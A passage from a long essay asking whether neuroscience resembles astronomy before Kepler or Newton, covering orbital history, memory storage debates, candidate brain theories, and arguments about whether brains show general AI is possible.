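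But Kepler could now calculate distances as well as directions, and the model got the distances wrong. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* says he gave it up for that reason, although he kept using it to calculate directions quickly.

If Kepler instead put the Sun and the equant equally far from the centre, the distances came out about right but the directions did not. In radians, the error in direction is approximately

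(e²/4) sin 2M

Here e is the eccentricity, a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. M is the angle the planet would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun if it had moved at a constant speed. For Mars, e is about 0.093, so the error reaches 0.0022 radians, or between seven and eight arcminutes, an eighth of the way around the orbit. Kepler found an error of about eight arcminutes. Standard accounts say he found it while he was still using a circular orbit, and the formula supports them. *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020) places it later, when he was trying to fit an equant to an ellipse.

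*Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) notes that Kepler could easily have blamed the error of eight arcminutes on the observations or his own arithmetic. He trusted both and gave up the assumption that the orbit was a circle. Ptolemy could not have made this discovery, because his data were accurate only to one degree and he could not have noticed such a small error.

Kepler took several years to find a replacement. He tried an egg-shaped orbit, and worked out that the true path lies inside the circle by about 430 parts in 100,000 at the sides. *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011) translates a passage in which he describes coming across the secant of 5°18′, perhaps by chance. This angle is the largest between the Sun and the centre of the orbit as seen from Mars. Its secant is 1.00429, which exceeds 1 by 429 parts in 100,000. The near match with his 430 gave him a rule for the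 planet's distance from the Sun. The rule led him to an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, one of the two points that define the curve. He published this law in 1609, together with a second, that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

### The third law

Kepler's third law, which he published in 1619, connects the planets with one another. If T is the time a planet takes to go around the Sun, in years, and a is half the length of its orbit, measured in units of the Earth's, then

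T² = a³

For Mars, a is 1.524 and T is 1.881, so a³ and T² are both about 3.54. For Jupiter, a is 5.204 and T is 11.862, so both are about 141. *Modeling the role of gravitation in metabolic processes* quotes Kepler as writing that he at first believed he was dreaming.

Ptolemy's figures already contained this pattern. Rushkin converts them into modern terms and gets 1.519 for the size of Mars's orbit and 1.881 years for its period, so the cube of the size is 3.50 and the square of the period is 3.54. Jupiter's figures give 142 and 141, though Saturn's match less well. Ptolemy had no reason to look for the pattern, because his model did not include the planets' distances from the Sun, only the ratio of the epicycle to the deferent for each planet. Copernicus's rearrangement turned these separate ratios into distances on a common scale.

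The comparison's best support for optimism is that people can have the numbers for a simple law for centuries without arranging them in a way that reveals it. But neuroscientists can't tell from this history whether they are in the same position.

### Knowing what to measure

Brahe had little reason to wonder what to measure, because astronomers wanted to predict where the planets would appear, and he recorded where they appeared. Kepler also needed distances, but he could work them out from Brahe's angles. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is at a different point in its own orbit. Two sightings 687 days apart therefore give two lines from different places to the same point, and Mars is where the lines cross.

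Neuroscientists want to explain behaviour and thought, but they record spikes, the glow of active cells or blood flow, and they have not agreed on which features of these signals matter. The mouse study that Hoel describes in The Intrinsic Perspective casts doubt even on the averaged response, one of the most common measurements in the field. In the worm, some signals bypass the wiring. Quantities that were not recorded are also harder to work out from those that were, which is why the 50 models of the fly's visual system disagreed about the cell T4c.

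Brahe's choice of what to measure may look obvious only because Kepler succeeded, and neuroscientists have sometimes chosen as well as Brahe did. As a fly turns, experimenters can record the direction it is facing and the position of the bump of activity in its compass circuit, each of which is a single angle. That may be part of the reason this circuit also has one of the field's most compact explanations.

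Kepler also knew how large an error he could tolerate. Eight arcminutes is one part in 2,700 of a full circle, and he could be confident that Brahe's data were more accurate than that. The digital twin of mouse visual cortex misses more than half of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's responses. A gap that large shows that something is missing, but it gives few clues about what. The cause could be attention, a neuromodulator or the design of the model.

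### Whether a connectome resembles Brahe's tables

A 2014 article on the Oxford University Press blog describes a connectome as essentially a table. It calls mapping the wiring a necessary first step, as sequencing the genome was for genetics.

Brahe's tables recorded how a few bodies moved over many years, so Kepler could test a law of motion against them. A connectome records how an animal's neurons were connected when it died, and the wiring alone isn't enough to test a rule about how their activity changes. The nearest equivalent in astronomy might be a list of which bodies influence which, without their masses or positions. Recordings of living neurons are closer to what Brahe collected.

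Kepler didn't need such a list because he could treat each planet as if only it and the Sun existed. Modellers of neural circuits cannot isolate neurons in this way, and Lappalainen and colleagues needed the detailed wiring to predict which cells detect motion. A connectome may therefore matter more to neuroscience than any comparable list did to astronomy, but a Kepler of neuroscience would still look for laws in other observations.

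Brenner and Sejnowski (2011), in *Understanding the Human Brain*, suggest a better precedent for the large cataloguing projects in neuroscience. They write that Carl Linnaeus's classification of species turned data into knowledge but did not lead to an understanding of why the species existed. Darwin published his explanation about a century later, drawing on fossils, the geography of species and the experience of animal breeders as well as classification. People who map connectomes also name the parts and sort them into types, and they too may need other kinds of evidence to explain what they have sorted.

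### How simple the brain's regularities are

Kepler was fortunate to study a simple system. The Sun is so much heavier than the planets that each one moves almost as if the others were absent, so a few numbers are enough to describe its orbit. He could even generalise from a single planet. According to *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics*, he barely checked the other planets before concluding that their orbits were also ellipses, because he was convinced that "the harmony of nature demanded that all have similar habits".

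Kepler turned out to be right, but the same conviction had misled him before. In 1596 he had proposed that the planets' spheres fit around the five regular solids, with a cube between Saturn and Jupiter, and Boccaletti notes that this did not match reality. A neuroscientist who generalised from one circuit as boldly as Kepler did from one planet would often be wrong, since even the fly and the locust have differently wired compass circuits that do the same job.

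Brains have some simple regularities, such as the equations for the spike, but most of the known ones are local. In *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019), Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues wrote that neuroscientists had no generally accepted theory of how large networks of neurons produce the brain's main functions. Neuroscientists did not even have a well-established model of how neurons in the primary visual cortex together produce their preferences for stripes at particular angles, about sixty years after David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered those preferences. The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* reports on a 2026 analysis that divided the field's research into 175 clusters and found none organised around a theory. That is good evidence of how neuroscientists divide up their work, but it doesn't show whether there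 is a theory to find.

Some scientists doubt that neuroscience should wait for laws like Kepler's. *Lost in translation* proposes a cognitive neuroscience more like meteorology than clockmaking, and accepts that prediction might replace understanding. Meteorologists already know the relevant physics, and they forecast by simulating it with many detailed measurements, without waiting for a short law of the weather. If brains are similar, the equations we already have for neurons may be the closest anyone will get to Kepler's laws, and most of the remaining work is measurement and computing. Marder (2015) takes a middle position in *Understanding Brains*. She thinks researchers need both the biological details and the ability to see past them to general principles, and that intuition may become more important as the data grow.

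### Whether neural models are closer to Ptolemy or Kepler

Einevoll and colleagues compare Ptolemy's model to the standard descriptions of which stimuli make a neuron respond. Both fit the observations but offer little insight into the mechanism. Researchers now train transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on recordings of neural activity. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* extends the comparison to these transformers, relying on an experiment in which the true laws were known.

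Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planetary positions, and trained a transformer to predict each next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In three of the formulas, the force did not depend on distance.

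The failure was partly due to the model's design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer exact coordinates instead of dividing space into thousands of bins, and added noise to its training data so that it learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force more accurately than the ellipse (0.999 for the force). The network that had learned ellipses made better long-range predictions because it coped better with noise.

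The model that predicts best may not contain the mechanism, so a neuroscientist who ranks models only by their predictions could discard the more informative one. Liu and colleagues also had knowledge that neuroscientists lack. They chose two positions because Newton's equations require only two, and they knew which quantities to look for inside the network.

The Transmitter goes too far, however, in claiming that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced Ptolemy's system. Kepler came between them, and a failed prediction led him to the ellipse. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025) similarly argues that neuroscience researchers can use better prediction to choose between theories and to find out which features make a model succeed, even though better prediction is not in itself an explanation.

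Kepler's rejected model of Mars may be a closer match for a digital twin than either Ptolemy's system or the ellipse. It gave directions to within two arcminutes but failed on distances, which he had not used to fit it. Identifying cell types was a mild test of the mouse model on something it had not been fitted to, and it partly succeeded. Predicting the effect of silencing some of the cells would be a harder test. If an engineer built a machine from such a model, the model might be accurate for everything its makers had checked but wrong about something the machine needed. The model of the fly's motion-detecting network is closer to the ellipse, because its parts correspond to real cells and its makers did not fit it to recordings of those cells' activity.

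Even a model like Ptolemy's can contain something true. The Earth's orbit was there in his epicycles, though Copernicus found it only some 1,400 years later. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, looked for similar hidden structure in a deep network that predicts the retina's responses, and extracted an account of how the retina signals departures from expected input. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, argue more generally that neuroscientists can use such networks for prediction without giving up understanding.

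## The comparison with Galileo and Newton

The comparison with Brahe and Kepler implies that neuroscientists have good observations and lack only the laws behind them. Some critics think more is missing. A few say the field has no general theory like Isaac Newton's, and others compare the study of the mind with physics before Galileo, when scholars had not yet learned to ask the right questions. Galileo and Kepler were contemporaries, so these comparisons differ less in period than in what the science is supposed to lack.

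### What Galileo and Newton added

Galileo wanted to know how things fall. Falling objects moved too fast for his clocks, so he rolled balls down a gently sloping groove and timed them by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel. He found that the distance a ball rolled grew with the square of the time. A ball that rolled one unit in the first interval had rolled four by the end of the second and nine by the end of the third.

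Galileo used two methods that physicists have relied on ever since, controlled experiment and idealisation. In his experiments, he built artificial situations to separate one influence from the others. To idealise, he treated friction and air resistance as disturbances and reasoned about how a perfect ball would roll without them. Noam Chomsky told Katz that Galileo had trouble persuading his aristocratic patrons that this made sense. They could ask why he should study frictionless planes, which do not exist, instead of the growth of flowers. Chomsky answers that a study of flowers at that time would have produced, at best, statistics about what they looked like.

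Newton added a theory that covered both falling objects and planets. In his *Principia* (1687), he related force to changes in motion and proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance between them. Kepler's third law follows in three lines. A planet of mass m circles the Sun, of mass M, at distance a and speed v, completing each orbit in time T. G is a constant that sets the strength of gravity.

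GMm/a² = mv²/a

v = 2πa/T

T² = (4π²/GM) a³

In the first line, gravity supplies the force that keeps the planet on its circle. The second gives the planet's speed as the length of the circle divided by the time of one orbit. Substituting the second into the first gives the third, which is Kepler's law. The planet's own mass cancels out, so 4π²/GM is the same for every planet. Newton showed that the law also holds for ellipses, if a is half the ellipse's length.

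Kepler had found the pattern without knowing why it held. Newton's theory explains it, and also applies to motions that Kepler's law does not cover. Near the ground, objects fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so by the inverse-square law its acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller, or 0.0027. Its distance of 384,000 kilometres and its period of 27.3 days give the same figure. The theory also corrects Kepler's law slightly. A more exact derivation replaces the Sun's mass, M, with M + m, where m is the planet's mass, and this makes Jupiter's year about two days shorter than Kepler's law implies.

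### Chomsky's "pre-Galilean" stage

In his interview with Katz, Chomsky says that "with regard to cognitive science, we're kind of pre-Galilean", and later that people in the emerging cognitive sciences don't know what they are looking for any more than Galileo did. Both remarks are about the study of the mind. When he speaks of neuroscience specifically, he compares it unfavourably with the physics of a century ago, a much later stage than Galileo's physics.

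He thinks researchers should copy Galileo's willingness to be puzzled by ordinary things. For centuries scholars were satisfied with the explanation that steam rises and a cup falls because each moves toward its natural place. Galileo found this explanation puzzling, and soon discovered that most intuitions about falling objects were wrong.

Chomsky's example is the sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim." English speakers connect "instinctively" with "swim", although "fly" is closer and would make more sense. A rule that chose the nearest verb would be easier to compute, but speakers follow the structure of the sentence. *The Galilean Challenge* also cites brain-imaging research from Milan, in which people used invented languages. Their language areas responded normally when the rules were based on sentence structure, but the activity was diffuse when the rules depended on word order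 alone. Chomsky takes this to mean that people were treating the second task as a puzzle.

The example shows what a good question can reveal, even if Chomsky's answer is wrong. Conscious Entities (2012), a blog on the philosophy of mind, objects that Chomsky treats language too much like a sealed-off code. Its author thinks children often understand from context what somebody means, and use that to work out the words.

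Many neuroscientists' methods are well past Galileo's. Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage clamp and the recordings of the fly's compass in darkness both isolated one influence from the others, as Galileo's sloping groove did. Chomsky's complaint applies better to a kind of study that Katz describes, in which researchers put a mouse in a learning task and record as many neurons as possible without first asking what problem the brain is solving. Chomsky concedes that such studies may produce useful information, but he thinks researchers can miss the parts that do the computing if they have no idea what those parts should do.

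Chomsky also warns against assuming that neuroscience will eventually absorb psychology. Early in the twentieth century, chemists could calculate the results of reactions but could not derive their methods from physics, so some people doubted that chemistry was a real science. The two fields were unified after quantum mechanics replaced the old physics, while chemistry hardly changed. Chomsky suspects that psychology and neuroscience will be unified in a similar way, with neuroscience changing more. He has no proof, but he does suggest what might change in neuroscience.

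### Whether neuroscientists look for memory in the wrong place

The candidate is Gallistel's computer-like memory, which he and the computer scientist Adam King defend in a 2009 book. Their argument starts with what animals can do. A desert ant wanders about looking for food and then walks straight back to its nest. One way to do this is to keep two running totals, x for how far east it has gone and y for how far north. Each time the ant walks a distance d at an angle θ from east, it updates them:

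x → x + d cos θ

y → y + d sin θ

After an ant walks three metres east and four metres north, its totals are 3 and 4, so the nest is five metres away. To keep these totals, the ant has to store a number, find it again, add to it and store the result. Chomsky calls the necessary operations "read", "write" and "address", and thinks nobody will find them by studying how synapses get stronger.

In Nautilus' *Here's Why Most Neuroscientists Are Wrong About the Brain* (2015), Gallistel says he has asked roomfuls of neuroscientists whether the brain stores information by changing synapses, and they all say yes. When he asks how a synapse could store a number, they are stumped or refuse to answer. He thinks molecules inside neurons are more likely to store information, since DNA already stores inherited information in cells. As evidence, he cites experiments at Lund University on Purkinje cells,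 large neurons in the cerebellum. The cells learned the time between two stimuli, and the results suggested that they stored it internally rather than in their synapses. However, a cell might time an interval with a slow chemical process, without storing anything like a computer's string of digits.

The Brains Blog's *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review of Gallistel and King's book, agrees that animals need a memory they can write to and read from, but argues that neuroscientists do have room for one. The reviewer points out that Gallistel and King themselves mention two ways to build it from parts neuroscientists already accept. Neurons could hold information for a short time by keeping one another active, and for longer in the strengths of their connections. The reviewer adds that researchers tested molecular theories of memory around the 1950s and dropped them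 for lack of evidence. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, a defence of models built from networks of simple units, takes a position between the two, accepting something like Gallistel's claim for more sophisticated thinking but not for the ant.

Research on the fly partly answers Gallistel's question. The fly's compass stores an angle. If cells further along the pathway represent arrows as waves of activity, adding two waves cell by cell gives the wave for the sum of the two arrows, which is the addition that the ant needs. But the stored number lasts only as long as the activity does, whereas people keep long-term memories through operations in which surgeons interrupt normal brain activity by cooling the body and stopping the circulation.

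Gallistel and King compare their missing mechanism to the gene. Biologists were right to believe in genes before they knew what genes were made of and before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. The Brains Blog's reviewer replies that nobody could examine the structure of DNA at the time, while anatomists worked out the basic structure of the nervous system a century ago. Conscious Entities argues similarly that if the brain contained recognisable parts of a Turing machine, somebody should have found them by now. But failing to find something is evidence against it only if people have looked in the right way. Wiring maps leave out most of a neuron's molecules, so they are a poor place to look for a molecular memory.

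Most neuroscientists still favour synapses as the place where memories are stored. In 2016, *What is memory?*, a collection of views from memory researchers, declared "a clear consensus" that particular groups of synapses store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists to test this, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Respondents were more divided on whether a specific memory could, in principle, be read from a perfect snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, with 45.6% thinking it could and 32.1% thinking it could not. They also had no consensus on how fine the details that matter for memory are. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists with working email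 addresses responded, so the percentages are a rough guide. One of the three authors works for a biostasis foundation, which has an interest in whether preserved brains retain memories.

The evidence is less settled than the majority suggests. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that most studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive proof was still missing 70 years after Donald Hebb published the theory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention an awkward finding about dendritic spines, the small bumps on neurons where many synapses form. Some spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something other than the spines must preserve their positions. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) tries to combine the two theories, and both may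 well be partly right.

Experimenters have learned to manipulate memories without settling how neurons store them. Since 2012, they have been able to label the cells active while an animal learns and later reactivate them with light, which makes the animal behave as if it remembers. Other teams have erased memories, created false ones and linked separate ones. These experiments identify cells that matter to a memory, but they don't show whether those cells store information in their synapses or inside the cell.

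Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, warn that memory research could become "data-rich but understanding-poor". They propose thinking of a memory trace as a pattern of causes that different physical parts could produce, instead of one stable thing. If they are right, both Gallistel and his opponents may be wrong to expect a single storage mechanism. Either way, memory research is further along than "pre-Galilean" suggests, because it has rival answers to a clear question and some experiments that bear on it.

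### Marcus's missing Newton

Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* in December 2012 that neuroscience had yet to find "its Newton, let alone its Einstein". The Neurocritic's *The Mainstreaming of Neurocriticism* (2012) placed the article in a wave of criticism of brain scans and the coloured pictures made from them. The longer passage in The Dish's *Scratching The Brain's Surface* (2012) explains the remark. Marcus suspected that most of the relevant activity takes place among individual neurons, which brain scans cannot show, and said scientists were struggling to explain, even in principle, how groups of neurons relate to complex behaviour.

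In Scientific American's *Does Neuroscience need a Newton?*, a neuroscientist who blogs as Scicurious argued that neuroscience could not have a Newton. Particles in the same conditions always behave the same way, she wrote, but the basic facts about neurons do not scale up. A chemical may always act on one type of receptor, but its effect depends on how much of it there is, how many receptors there are, which cells carry them, where those cells send their signals and how past activity has changed them. All of these factors can vary at every connection. She expects thousands of researchers to assemble many small truths instead.

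Her argument shows that predicting behaviour from neurons would be very hard, but a general theory does not have to make every prediction easy. Physicists cannot use Newton's laws to say where a falling leaf will land, and even three bodies attracting one another can move in ways that no simple formula describes. Chomsky adds that a subject tends to look endlessly varied to people who understand little of it. He quotes the biologist Gunther Stent, who wrote in 1984 that no general theory of how embryos develop was likely, only "a near infinitude of particulars". Chomsky says biologists have since found the variety of life to be very limited. His warning is useful, but a subject that really is endlessly varied would look the same at first, so the warning does not tell us which kind of subject the brain is.

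Zen Faulkes, a biologist, thought Marcus had overlooked several Newtons. NeuroDojo's *Nominees for the Newton of neuroscience* (2012) lists his candidates:

- Luigi Galvani, who discovered electricity in living things
- Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who established that the nervous system consists of separate cells
- Otto Loewi, who proved that neurons release chemical signals
- Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who explained how neurons send electrical ones.

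Their discoveries apply to almost all animals. Faulkes thinks people disregard these discoveries because they want neuroscience to explain the human mind rather than the nervous system.

He is right that these discoveries unify a great deal. But he is wrong to claim that Newton had no unifying theory, only three independent laws of motion and one of gravity. Deriving Kepler's law requires a law of motion and the law of gravity together, and the same two laws also account for the Moon's motion. Of his candidates, Hodgkin and Huxley come closest to such a theory, since they derived the spike and its speed from measurements of the membrane. But nobody can derive an animal's behaviour, even roughly, from their equations alone.

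By 2014 Marcus was asking for something different, a "bridge" between neuroscience and psychology like the one the structure of DNA had provided between heredity and chemistry. Faculty of Language (2014), a linguistics blog, notes that Gallistel likes the same analogy and that, on this view, we still don't know how the brain stores, retrieves and combines information. In *Awaiting a theory of neural weather* (2014), on Mind Hacks, Vaughan Bell doubted that one bridge would be enough. He argued that no special theory connects molecules to the weather, because meteorologists use different models for different phenomena. In his view, some mental functions, such as seeing where things are, map neatly onto the brain, but others, such as nostalgia, are partly cultural ideas and may not. Marcus replied in a comment that he did not expect a single law either, and that a patchwork was more likely.

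The disagreement is therefore smaller than the comparison with Newton implies, and some patches of understanding already exist. Another reader of Mind Hacks suggested reward prediction errors as an example, which psychologists had described before anyone linked them to dopamine. The fly's compass is a better example because researchers can connect its cells to its task in more detail.

### Two candidate theories

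Some scientists have proposed general theories anyway. One is that the cerebral cortex consists of many copies of a single circuit, and that areas for vision, hearing and planning differ mainly in the signals they receive. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) wrote that nearly four decades after this idea was proposed, scientists still had not agreed on whether such a circuit exists, either in anatomy or in function.

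The idea predicts that maps of different areas will show the same types of cell with much the same connections. The samples densely mapped so far are each about a cubic millimetre, too small to settle this. The idea also predicts that an area receiving unusual signals can take on unusual work. Scientific American quotes an example from Marcus's 2012 article: in people born blind, part of the visual cortex helps with understanding sentences. That fits the idea, though two areas could share some abilities without having identical circuits.

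Marcus and colleagues also objected that AI systems with a similarly uniform design had made little headway in reasoning or language. That objection is weaker now, because today's language models consist largely of repeated layers of the same design and handle both far better than the systems of 2014 did. Their success removes one reason to think such a design could not be enough, though it does not show that the cortex has one. Finding the cortex's repeated circuit would still leave most of its workings unexplained, just as knowing that the 6502 processor has a single type of transistor left most of the processor's workings unexplained.

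The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the mid-2000s, is more ambitious. It says that living things behave as if they were keeping a quantity called free energy low:

F = −ln p(o) + D

Here o is what the animal senses, and p(o) is the probability of o under the animal's internal model of the world. Surprise is measured by −ln p(o), which is 0.7 when the probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. D measures how far the animal's guess about the causes of its sensations is from the best guess its model allows, and is never negative. An animal can reduce D by improving its guess, which is Friston's account of perception. It can also reduce surprise by acting so that its sensations match what it expects.

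A common objection to the free energy principle is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should sit in a dark, silent room. Defenders reply that animals expect to eat, move and meet one another, so the room would surprise them. The reply is consistent, but it treats the animal's needs as expectations, and a theorist can explain almost any behaviour this way. Friston himself says the principle cannot be falsified and compares it to general principles of physics.

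Newton's law relating force to motion has a similar weakness by itself, since some force could account for any path a planet might take. It became a powerful theory when Newton added a definite law of gravity and used it for the planets, the Moon and falling objects. Researchers who use the free energy principle, by contrast, have to choose a new internal model for each animal and task. Their more specific models predict, for example, that cells in the cortex will respond less to an expected sight than to an unexpected one. Experimenters often find this, but cells also respond less to a repeated sight because they adapt to it. A successful test would support the particular model more than the principle behind it.

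### Electricity before Maxwell

In Mind Matters' *A Neuroscientist on the Limits of the “Cutting Edge” of His Field*, a neuroscientist using the pseudonym Joseph Green instead compares neuroscience to the study of electricity before James Clerk Maxwell published his equations. He says scientists could observe electricity and magnetism before Maxwell but did not understand the underlying rules, and that neuroscientists still lack the "mathematical magic" that will tie their data together. Mind Matters belongs to a centre that argues for human exceptionalism, which gives it a reason to stress what science cannot explain about people, so the comparison needs to be judged on the history.

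Physicists knew more before Maxwell than Green suggests. They had accurate laws for the force between charges, the magnetic effects of currents and the currents that changing magnetism produces. Maxwell combined these laws, added a missing term and found that the resulting equations allowed waves. In the 1860s he used electrical measurements to calculate the speed of these waves and got within 2% of the measured speed of light, so he concluded that light was such a wave. Neuroscientists have some accurate laws for single cells but nothing so exact for large circuits, so comparing their field with the study of electricity just before Maxwell makes neuroscience seem more mature than it is.

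The comparison works better for engineering. Telegraph companies were sending messages in the 1840s, about twenty years before Maxwell's theory. Green notes that people can already control robotic arms with signals from the brain, although nobody fully understands the signals. But the roundworm's wiring diagram leaves out too much, so he is wrong to say that researchers have complete data on the animal and lack only a unifying theory.

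Biology offers a more modest model of success. *The nervous system is the last part of the body*, an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, describes the goal as a simple picture of the nervous system like the one doctors have of the circulation, in which the heart pumps blood out through arteries and back through veins. That picture predicts very few numbers, but a doctor can use it to work out what a blocked artery will do. Even without equations, a similar picture of the brain would greatly help someone decide which of the brain's features a machine needs.

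### Whether a stage implies a date

The time a science takes to reach a general theory depends heavily on where one starts counting. Newton's *Principia* appeared 78 years after Kepler's ellipse, so someone who thinks neuroscience has reached Kepler's stage might expect a general theory in about that time. Other histories seem at first to support this estimate, but they give different waits from different starting points.

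| Starting point | General theory | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus puts the Sun at the centre, 1543 | Newton, 1687 | 144 |
| Kepler's ellipse, 1609 | Newton, 1687 | 78 |
| Coulomb's law of electric force, 1785 | Maxwell, 1865 | 80 |
| Ørsted links electricity and magnetism, 1820 | Maxwell, 1865 | 45 |
| Mendel's laws of heredity, 1866 | Structure of DNA, 1953 | 87 |
| Biologists rediscover Mendel, 1900 | Structure of DNA, 1953 | 53 |

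Historians can choose these starting points because they know what each discovery led to. Nobody knows which discovery in neuroscience, if any, will turn out to be the equivalent of Kepler's ellipse. Counting 78 years from Galvani's experiments, published in 1791, gives 1869. Counting from Hebb's theory of learning gives 2027, and from Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, 2030. If the equivalent discovery has not been made yet, there is no date to count from.

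Even with an agreed starting point, one case would be very weak evidence about the rate. If general theories arrived at random, with the same average wait in every science, a single wait of 78 years would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average wait of anywhere from 21 years to about 3,100. That assumption is also too generous, because the table includes only sciences in which a general theory arrived, and Scicurious may be right that neuroscience will never have one.

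Neuroscience also has many more researchers. Kepler worked on the orbit of Mars almost alone, whereas more than 30,000 people attend the Society for Neuroscience's meeting each year, according to Scicurious. More researchers might shorten the wait and a harder subject might lengthen it, but we can't tell from the history of astronomy which effect is larger.

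## Whether brains show that general AI is possible

The history of astronomy can't tell us when neuroscience will have a general theory of the brain, but people may not need one to decide whether general AI is possible. "Possible" here means that the laws of nature allow general AI and that people could build it, given enough time and effort.

### The argument in numbered premises

The simple argument from brains had two premises. Stating it in more detail makes it easier to see which parts depend on neuroscience:

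1. People can do the intellectual tasks that define general AI.
2. They can do them because of processes in their brains, working together with their bodies and surroundings.
3. Those processes are physical.
4. People could build an artificial system that reproduces whatever those abilities depend on, or that achieves them in some other way.
5. So people could build general AI.

| Premise | What neuroscience could show |
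|---|---|
| 1. People have the abilities | Nothing, because general AI is defined by what people can do |
| 2. The abilities come from brain processes | It could confirm or refute this, and has largely confirmed it |
| 3. The processes are physical | It could refute this by finding brain activity that no physical cause explains |
| 4. People could build such a system | It could make this less likely by finding that intelligence depends on something nobody can make or replace |

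Brain injuries can remove particular abilities, anaesthetics interrupt thought, and a surgeon can stop a patient mid-sentence by stimulating the right patch of cortex. These findings are evidence that thinking depends on the brain, though anyone who has seen a person drunk or concussed already has some. The evidence that brain processes are physical comes mostly from physics and chemistry, but neuroscientists have had many chances to find an exception. Hodgkin and Huxley, for instance, could have found that ordinary electrical forces were not enough to produce a spike.

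The claim that people could build such a system is the most doubtful, because something can exist without anyone being able to make another. People do create new general intelligences by having children, but that doesn't show they can build an artificial one.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, supports the claim about building by describing one way to do it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues as follows:

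- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
- (iii) If we emulate it, there will be AI.
- (iv) So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws. To emulate a machine is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate efforts to stop AI are among the things that might prevent it.

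Chalmers supports the claim that the brain is a machine by pointing out that every other organ seems to be one. He argues that people will be able to emulate it because computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and because scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems. It follows almost by definition that an emulation would be AI, since an emulation behaves roughly as a person does and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

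He also gives an argument that doesn't rely on neuroscience. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed a great deal of luck. We can't infer how much from its success on Earth, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where it succeeded. So the argument is better evidence that intelligence can arise by natural processes than that people can repeat the process in a reasonable time.

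Some people deny that the brain is a machine because they think a non-physical mind affects what the brain does. Chalmers takes this view seriously, partly because he has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is not physical. But he sees little evidence that anything non-physical changes people's behaviour in a way that an emulation could not copy. He does not consider the question completely settled.

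### Whether the brain does something no computer can

A digital computer follows explicit rules. If the brain does something that no set of rules can reproduce, no program can emulate it, however fast the computer. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds do something of this kind, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument.

Lucas and Penrose start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let F be a consistent set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic, meaning that F never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, then G would be false, and proving a false statement of this kind would make F inconsistent. So F cannot prove G, and G is true. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that G is true, and so can do something that F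 cannot. Since this works for any such F, they conclude that the mathematician cannot be following any fixed set of rules.

The usual reply is that the mathematician has shown only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To do better than F, she has to know that F is consistent. But if F were the rules of her own brain, they would be enormously long, nobody would have written them down, and her own mistakes would be reason to doubt their consistency.

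Penrose's argument also requires a physical process that computers cannot simulate. Known quantum physics is not enough, because an ordinary computer can simulate it, though very slowly. He therefore proposed that neurons use a quantum process that follows laws nobody has discovered. Experiments could count for or against this, so neuroscience does matter to this part of his argument. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the delicate quantum states would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a brain, while a neuron's spike takes about 10⁻³ seconds. Supporters disputed Tegmark's assumptions, but few neuroscientists accept the proposal.

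Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a physical system that uses some unusual process, and engineers could build a device that uses the same process. Penrose's argument therefore counts against general AI on ordinary computers, but not against every kind of artificial system.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but argue that general AI is mathematically impossible. They think engineers could achieve it only by emulating the human nervous system in software. That would require a mathematical model that predicts the nervous system's behaviour, and they argue that nobody can make such a model for a complex system. They conclude that no machine will ever match even the general abilities of a crow. The second edition, published in 2025,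 keeps the core argument.

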